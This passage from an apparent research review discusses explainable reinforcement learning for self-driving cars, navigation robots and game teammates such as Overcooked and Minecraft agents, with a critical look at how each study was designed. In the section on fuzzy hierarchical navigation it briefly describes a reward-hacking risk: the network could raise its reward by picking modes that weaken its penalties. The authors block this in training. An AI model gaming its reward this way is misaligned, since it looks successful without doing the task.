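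CEMA explained IGP2, a planner that searches through possible manoeuvres and is not a deep reinforcement learning policy. CEMA could in principle explain a learned policy too, since it only needs a way to simulate what would happen next.

In the user study, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best-rated explanations that other people had written. CEMA's explanations averaged 3.31 out of 5, and the human ones scored 0.16 lower, which was not a significant difference. Among participants who weren't told which explanations came from CEMA, the difference was 0.22, which was significant. People who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations reported slightly more trust in automated vehicles than people who answered beforehand, but they had read both kinds of explanation, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA's alone. The planner's decisions were sensible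 in all four scenes, so the study also can't show whether CEMA's explanations would make people trust a vehicle less when it drives badly.

### Explanations that mention a purpose

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied which explanations people give and prefer. They showed 54 people scripted animations from a set of 14, such as a car braking sharply when a ball rolls into the road. They told half the participants that the car was self-driving. All participants wrote down what the car did, how that served its goal, what had influenced it, and what would have to change for it to act differently.

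When asked only to describe the car's actions, people still mentioned purposes in 138 of 361 answers (38%), using phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to". When explaining the car's behaviour, people who thought it was self-driving mentioned purposes about as much as those who did not.

Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations. They gave slightly but significantly higher ratings to explanations of purposes and influences than to counterfactual ones. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was also the best predictor of whether people felt the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

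These cars followed a script, so they had no learned policy whose purpose an explanation could get right or wrong. An explanation of a learned policy may satisfy people even though the purpose it gives is false. For example, the false explanation "It jumped over the saw to reach the coin" would probably have scored well for the CoinRun agent. Participants in the study also did not have to predict what the car would do or decide whether to rely on it. The earlier comparison of trees, text and programs did test whether people could predict what a simulated car would do, but that car followed a small tree specified by a person. None of these driving studies therefore tested people's understanding of a deep reinforcement learning policy.

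### Taking over with only seconds to decide

Zhang and colleagues examined how drivers respond to a car's advice when time is short. Participants in a simulator with scripted driving pressed one of two keys instead of steering. The car first stated how accurate it was and later gave spoken advice on whether to avoid oncoming traffic, overtake or take a shorter route.

To score the decisions, the researchers had 315 other people rate possible outcomes from −10 to 10. Avoiding traffic when it was necessary scored 5.57, and failing to do so scored −3.96. Avoiding it unnecessarily scored 0.25, and carrying on when the way was clear scored 2.77. Suppose the car says there is no need to avoid anything, and its advice is right 90% of the time. The two choices are then worth

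$$\text{carry on: } 0.9 \times 2.77 + 0.1 \times (-3.96) = 2.10$$

$$\text{avoid: } 0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 5.57 = 0.78$$

If the advice is right only 60% of the time, carrying on is worth 0.08 and avoiding is worth 2.38. The best response to the same advice depends on how reliable the car is, which a driver can learn long before the emergency.

Two groups of 54 people made the decisions, one with a time limit and one without:

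| Time to decide | Average shortfall from the best possible score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| No limit (3.5 seconds on average) | 15.4% |

With less time, people followed the advice more often in the collision task and chose the cautious option more often in the other two tasks. One participant said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." Zhang and colleagues call both habits irrational. But by their own ratings, following is the best response to advice that is right 90% of the time, so the percentages only roughly measure how much worse people decide in a hurry. The group without a time limit also received advice of varying accuracy, which makes the last row less comparable.

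Nobody in these experiments received a reason for the advice. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which information from the system's manual did not help drivers during a takeover. In their own follow-up, they tested playing three beeps before the advice. Eight participants reached 79.0% of the best possible score when the beeps played only in situations where people tended to decide badly, 40.5% when they played every time and 29.0% without them. The selective beeps may therefore have helped even though they gave no reason, but eight people are too few to be sure. Their score without beeps was also well below the larger group's score with half a second.

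After deciding to take over, a driver still has to control the car. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to taking over safely. They used reinforcement learning to model the driver instead of the car. Their simulated driver misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that approach quickly, and acts after a delay. The model adjusts these tendencies to match how the real driver uses the wheel and pedals. In a study with 41 people, it predicted more of the dangerous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that did not adjust. A car could use these predictions to time its help, without explaining anything to the driver.

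### Highlighting the objects that affect a robot

Unlike the driving studies, *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of a deep reinforcement learning policy, which steered a simulated robot past furniture to a goal. The network used 15 lidar distance readings and the goal's position to set the robot's forward and turning speeds.

The researchers calculated how much a small change in each distance would change the forward speed. This is a simple form of the attribution behind saliency maps. They took the absolute values of the scores and rescaled them so that the highest was always 1. In virtual reality, each object had a white outline whose thickness showed its score.

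The 24 participants, who were 25 years old on average, watched the robot under four conditions: with outlines, with the lidar's rays drawn in the air, with both, and with neither. Each condition had 12 scenes with five objects each. The robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and the display stayed visible for one more second. Participants then ranked the objects by their importance to the robot. The correct ranking was based on the attribution scores.

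People's rankings agreed with the correct order significantly better with outlines (0.52 on average) than without (0.42), on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what guessing would give. Of the ten pairs that five objects form, people put roughly 7.6 in the right order with outlines and 7.1 without. Many evidently guessed that objects near the robot or in its way mattered most. The rays had no significant effect on the rankings.

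This was an easy test of the outlines, because their thickness displayed the correct answer. It shows that people could read some of the scores, but not that they could anticipate what the robot would do. The scores also concerned only the robot's forward speed, so a chair that made it swerve without slowing down might have had a thin outline.

Participants answered six questions about how well they felt they could perceive, understand and predict the robot, but they never had to predict where it would go. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating was 4.6 with neither display, 5.5 with either one and 5.6 with both. The rays alone made people feel they understood the robot better but did not significantly improve their rankings. Neither display significantly affected trust ratings.

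A nurse in the corridor would need to know whether the robot will pass on her left or her right. Researchers could test that by stopping the robot earlier, asking people to point to where it will go, and comparing their answers with its actual path. Participants also watched from a fixed position, so the study didn't show whether they would have moved out of the way in time.

### A navigation policy with a visible mode

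Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, built a readable step into the policy. One part of their network compresses the lidar readings, and a second turns the compressed readings into two numbers, called the mode, that represent safety and efficiency. A third part sets the robot's movement using the mode, the compressed readings, and information about the robot and its goal.

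Fuzzy rules, which can apply partly, convert the mode into five reward weights. These set how much speed, turning, progress, heading and closeness to obstacles count during training. The network could raise its reward without doing the task better by choosing modes that weaken the penalties. To prevent this, Qin and Zhao train the part that chooses the mode only on the task reward, which doesn't depend on these weights.

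In one run, the mode started at 0.46 for safety and 0.54 for efficiency. When the robot turned towards its goal near some obstacles, the penalty weight for turning fell from 0.68 to 0.35 and the weight for collisions rose to 0.73. Close to the goal, with obstacles nearby, the mode was 0.76 for safety and 0.24 for efficiency. An engineer can also see which rules were active at each step. A real robot showed similar changes in an open test area and a cluttered one.

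Qin and Zhao judged these values themselves by comparing them with how a person would navigate. They did not test the values with other people, so nobody knows whether seeing "safety 0.76" would help a nurse predict the robot's next move.

The numbers may also explain less of the robot's behaviour than they seem to. The reward weights affect training, but the trained robot doesn't use them to choose a movement. The last part of the network also receives the compressed lidar readings directly, so its output could depend very little on the mode. In a narrow corridor, a version trained throughout to imitate another controller stayed in safety mode, while the main version moved towards efficiency. Their success rates still developed similarly. An engineer could check whether the mode matters by fixing it at "efficiency" and measuring whether the robot passes closer to obstacles.

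### When an accurate explanation takes the driver's eyes off the road

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h needs its driver to take over within four seconds. Its screen shows the message "Slowing down because the right lane is closed ahead and the car beside us is not making room." The message is true and names exactly the inputs that made the policy slow down. Without it, a driver who needs three seconds to take over would have one second to spare. If the driver first spends two seconds reading it, the car covers 56 metres in the meantime and the driver takes over one second too late.

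This explanation would score perfectly on a fidelity test, and the driver might rate it highly after a safer trip. If the car read it aloud, the driver's eyes would be free, but listening also takes attention. By the standard Feng proposes for questions to the driver, the message on the screen isn't worth showing, because it doesn't help the driving decision enough to justify the attention and time it takes.

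A shorter message, such as "Car on your right", might direct the driver's eyes to the hazard and save more time than it takes to hear. To test this, researchers would have to give drivers the same four seconds with the long message, the short one or no message, and measure how they steer and brake. Asking drivers whether they feel ready isn't enough because, as Feng notes, "I'm ready" may express only confidence in the car or a willingness to cooperate.

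The timing of an explanation can matter as much as its length. Two kilometres before the lane closure, the driver would have 72 seconds, so reading a full sentence would do little harm. But the car can only explain in advance what it has already detected. If the policy has mistaken a parked lorry for open road, the car won't give an early message about it.

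## People working with a learned teammate

In a team, the person and the agent act at the same time, whereas a doctor can think about a recommended dose before anyone gives it to the patient. Suppose a nurse and a hospital robot are making beds together and run out of sheets. If both go to the linen cupboard, one trip is wasted, and if each leaves it to the other, the bed stays unmade. Whether either should go depends on what the other does, so each has to predict the other.

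This complicates the idea of appropriate reliance, which assumes that the agent's action is right or wrong before the person responds. It also means explanations take time away from the work, because the nurse isn't making beds while she reads why the robot went to the cupboard.

A team can do well because the agent is a good partner or because the person understands it. To measure the effect of understanding alone, researchers have to keep the policy the same and change only what people learn about it. Only some experiments have done this.

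### Overcooked-AI and agents that trained with their own copies

Many researchers use Overcooked-AI, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) describes how the cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a delivery zone.

At each step a player can move one square, pick up or put down an object, or stay still. The team earns 20 points per soup, according to *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025). In one of the five standard kitchens, a barrier forces the cooks to pass everything over a counter, and in others they easily block each other in narrow passages.

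An agent can learn this game by playing with a copy of itself, which researchers call self-play. Suppose both copies happen to walk clockwise around a central counter. Neither meets anyone coming the other way, so neither learns how to respond. A person who walks anticlockwise then puts the agent in situations that never came up in training.

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes an agent trained by self-play in a game set in a small kitchen. The agent delivered about 7.5 soups per game with a copy of itself, but substantially fewer with the 23 people who each played 20 games with it. The human-agent teams did not improve significantly over the 20 games, whereas 18 pairs of people improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, which would hide any learning by its human partner. People are also slower and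 less precise than a program, so mismatched habits probably explain only part of the drop in deliveries.

Developers have trained agents with imitations of human players or with a varied population of artificial partners (fictitious co-play), but neither method guarantees a flexible partner. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, using a publicly available agent trained with human-like partners. When the person put an ingredient on the central counter for the agent to pass on, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored 0. When the person copied the agent's habit of carrying everything around the kitchen alone, the team scored 40. Understanding this agent would have helped a person reach 40 points, but the agent still would not have accepted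 a handover.

### Building a house in Minecraft

The Minecraft experiments by Paleja and colleagues are among the most thorough tests of explanations during teamwork. A person and an agent worked together on a four-level house with 89 pieces. Only the person could build, while the agent chopped wood, mined stone, made tools and planks, and left spare materials in a shared chest.

The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand as two small decision trees. One inferred whether the person was building, chopping or crafting, and the other used that inference to choose the agent's next job. The experiments therefore tested how people use explanations of a teammate, but not whether anyone can produce good explanations of a deep network.

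In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase naming the agent's current job ("Chop Birch Wood"), and the full trees with the active path highlighted. Every two minutes the game stopped for questions on the three levels of situation awareness. Explanations did not improve perception, probably because everyone could already see the game from the agent's point of view. Both kinds of explanation improved comprehension, the trees more than the phrase, but only the trees significantly improved projection, the ability to predict what the agent would do.

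In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience played with the agent themselves. They first built the house alone, then built it three times with the agent, once under each condition. The researchers told them that they were playing with three different agents, but the program was the same each time, so any difference between conditions came from the display.

The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided participants into 17 experts and 13 novices:

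- **Novices** finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. The trees did not make them faster than no explanation.
- **Experts** took significantly longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing, and not just its choice of job.

The trees had been best for people who only watched, but they didn't speed up anyone who also had to build a house. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already understood this cooperative agent well enough, so the display mostly distracted them. That is plausible, but they divided the participants into experts and novices only after seeing the data, and both groups were small. The "novices" also knew the game, so the result may not apply to complete beginners.

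People rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when they saw its trees than when they saw no explanation, even though neither group worked faster with the trees.

### Teammates whose rules people can edit

In their 2024 study, Paleja and colleagues let people change a learned teammate. Fifty people played four rounds in each of two Overcooked kitchens, one with a barrier between the cooks and one without. In the open kitchen, a soup that mixed onions and tomatoes earned more than a soup with one ingredient, which rewarded cooks for passing ingredients to each other. Ten people took part under each of five conditions:

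| Between rounds | The agent's policy | Significant improvement over four rounds in the open kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The person edited the agent's tree | A tree that the person changed | Yes |
| The agent retrained for five minutes, then the person saw its tree | A tree that training could change | Yes |
| The person saw the agent's tree | A fixed tree | No |
| The person saw a neutral page | The same fixed tree | No |
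| The person saw a neutral page | A fixed neural network, trained by fictitious co-play | No |

No group improved significantly in the kitchen with the barrier.

The researchers trained the trees with reinforcement learning, using a type of tree related to the trees with gradual answers described earlier. Small trees learned poorly, so they trained trees with 256 leaves and then pruned them. The inputs were 13 yes-or-no facts, coded as 1 or 0, about things such as what each cook was holding. The pruning program works down from the top of the tree and keeps track of the values each input can still have.

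Suppose the tree's first question is whether the person is holding an onion. On the "yes" side, that input can only be 1. If the same question appears again on that side, its "no" branch can never apply, so the program removes that branch without changing the tree's behavior.

After pruning, the tree for the barrier kitchen had two leaves, and so only one branching point, while the tree for the open kitchen had three leaves. Each leaf holds probabilities for actions such as fetching an onion. The agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities, so even someone who understood the tree perfectly might not know what the agent would do next.

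Comparing the visible and hidden versions of the fixed tree is the cleanest test of understanding, because the policy was the same in both. Seeing the tree brought no measurable benefit. However, with ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, and a tree with one or two questions may leave little to explain.

In the open kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than people who could only look at it. But their edits also changed the partner, so we can't attribute this gain to understanding alone. Someone could have tried changes at random and kept those that worked. People familiar with decision trees improved more in that kitchen, though, which suggests that understanding contributed.

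The neural network did better than all four kinds of tree in the barrier kitchen, and better than all but the editable tree in the open one. But it had already been the stronger player with simulated partners, averaging 403 points compared with the tree's 315 in the barrier kitchen, and 295 compared with 171 in the open one. The study therefore doesn't show that people work better with an opaque agent when both agents are equally good.

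None of the teams in the open kitchen came close to the 408 scored by two scripted cooks that followed a simple rule for sharing ingredients. Two scripted cooks that worked separately scored 306. The 408 is a demanding standard because both cooks were programs written to fit each other, and neither played with a person. But even with their own simulated partners, the learned policies scored less than the cooks that worked separately. About a third of the network's training partners acted at random, and Paleja and colleagues suspect that this taught it to work alone.

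### Spoken and written messages from a learned policy

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* tested explanations of a policy trained with reinforcement learning. One part of the policy, the manager, chooses among twelve subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and another part, the worker, carries out the movements. The manager's choice determines what the worker does, so a message naming the subtask is an intrinsic explanation.

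The manager makes a new choice at every step, ten times a second. In a pilot, eight students found a constant stream of messages overwhelming. The researchers therefore sent messages at least six seconds apart and only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way or the agent changed its subtask.

The 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, played four 80-second games. Fourteen received no messages, 14 read messages at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same messages spoken. The average score was 125.0 without messages and 114.2 with them. The difference, worth about half a soup, was not statistically significant.

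The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, nearly a whole soup, but it does provide some evidence against a large benefit from the messages. The spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval from about 25 points worse with messages to about 4 points better, so an average gain of even one soup per game is unlikely for experienced gamers in this kitchen.

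Scores rose by about 9 points per game with messages and 5 without, but this difference wasn't significant either. The researchers suggest that messages may help people adapt to the agent. If the reported scores are averages over all four games, though, these rates imply that the groups with messages started about 18 points behind and ended about 4 behind. Messages may instead have distracted people at first and then become easier to ignore.

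People who heard the messages felt a weaker bond with the agent. They rated the bond 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people who read the messages and 4.7 for people who received none. This difference remained significant after correction for the 13 scales tested. The researchers think a spoken message sounds like a commitment, which the manager can't keep because it may change its choice a tenth of a second later. One participant who read the messages complained that in the last two games the agent kept announcing one task and then doing another.

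If so, the messages described the policy accurately but were still misleading about what would happen in the next few seconds. The weaker bond could also have come from an unpleasant computer voice, and the group that read the messages is a poor comparison because several people in it didn't notice them until late in the experiment. The shorter conference version of *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* reported no significant effects on people's ratings of the agent, so the finding needs replication.

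### Explaining several agents at once

A nurse might have to work with a team of robots, each of which follows its own policy and observes only its own surroundings. If each robot were explained separately, she would have to work out for herself how they cooperate.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* combines the agents' records into one diagram. Suppose robot 1 fetches linen, robot 2 clears the corridor, and the two then move a bed together. Robot 3 restocks gloves. The diagram has arrows from the linen and the corridor to the bed, because both tasks came before the move. It has no arrow between the gloves and the bed, because the robots' separate records don't show which came first.

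A program uses many such diagrams to answer questions. If the nurse asks when the robots move the bed, it might answer that the linen must be there, the corridor must be clear, and the gloves *may* need restocking. In a first study, 20 people correctly answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions about a team when they saw summaries based on these diagrams, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate graph for each agent. In the second study, mentioned earlier, participants made better predictions with the program's answers than with explanations merged from the separate graphs.

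These comparisons favoured the new method because the alternatives came from single-agent methods and did not represent cooperation. The answers can also become useless when the agents' work is loosely connected. In a simulated warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, one type of question produced 153 conditions that "may" apply and none that must apply.

All the participants were observers, as in the simulated rescue mission that Zhang and colleagues used. The findings may not apply to people who are busy with a task, because the trees in the Minecraft study helped only the people who were watching.

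### A policy tree that predicts its human partner

Researchers can also improve coordination by making the agent better at predicting the person. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, built an Overcooked agent from two trees:

$$\hat z_t = T_{\text{pred}}(x_t), \qquad a_t = T_{\text{act}}(x_t, \hat z_t)$$

Here x describes the kitchen and recent actions. The first tree uses x to predict the partner's behaviour, ẑ, and the second uses x and ẑ to choose the agent's action, a. If a soup is ready and the first tree predicts that the person will deliver it, the agent can start preparing onions for the next one.

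The language model GPT-4o wrote the trees. A program then tested them in the game, and the model used a record of what went wrong to revise individual branches. An early version, for example, fetched a dish as soon as any soup was ready, even if a pot still needed onions. After the model fixed this and other faults, the average score in one kitchen rose from 160.0 to 186.7. The method trains no neural network, so the trees are a readable alternative to a deep reinforcement learning policy rather than an explanation of one.

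Twenty volunteers, nearly all new to the game, played with the agent and two variants of it. The full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens. The variant that made no predictions did worst, and the variant whose action tree did not use the predictions scored in between. With artificial partners, however, that middle variant beat the full version in six of ten settings. The researchers suggest that using predictions directly is less reliable when the partner's actions are hard to interpret.

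The volunteers learned the rules and controls and played at least five practice rounds, but the procedure did not include showing them the trees. The gains therefore came from a better partner. The trees' readability helped the language model find and repair faulty branches, but the study did not test whether it would help a person.

### Whether the gain stays with the agent or the person

Some evidence suggests that information about an opaque teammate can help. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* describes a 2024 study by Chenxu Wang and colleagues, who trained a separate network to predict an Overcooked agent's next moves and showed these predictions to the person. This improved coordination without requiring the agent itself to be interpretable. Unlike the name of a subtask, such a display directly shows people where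 the agent is about to go.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of gain from editable agents by pairing each edited agent with a newcomer who has never seen its tree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that teams score 170 before editing and 230 afterwards. If newcomers scored 220 with the edited agents, most of the gain would come from the better partner. If they scored only 180, most of it would depend on what the editors had learned about the agent or on how well the edits suited them personally.

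The difference would matter on a hospital ward. If one nurse's edits make the robot a better partner for everyone, the next shift benefits without any training. But if the edits help mainly because she knows what she changed, her colleagues may find the robot harder to work with than before.
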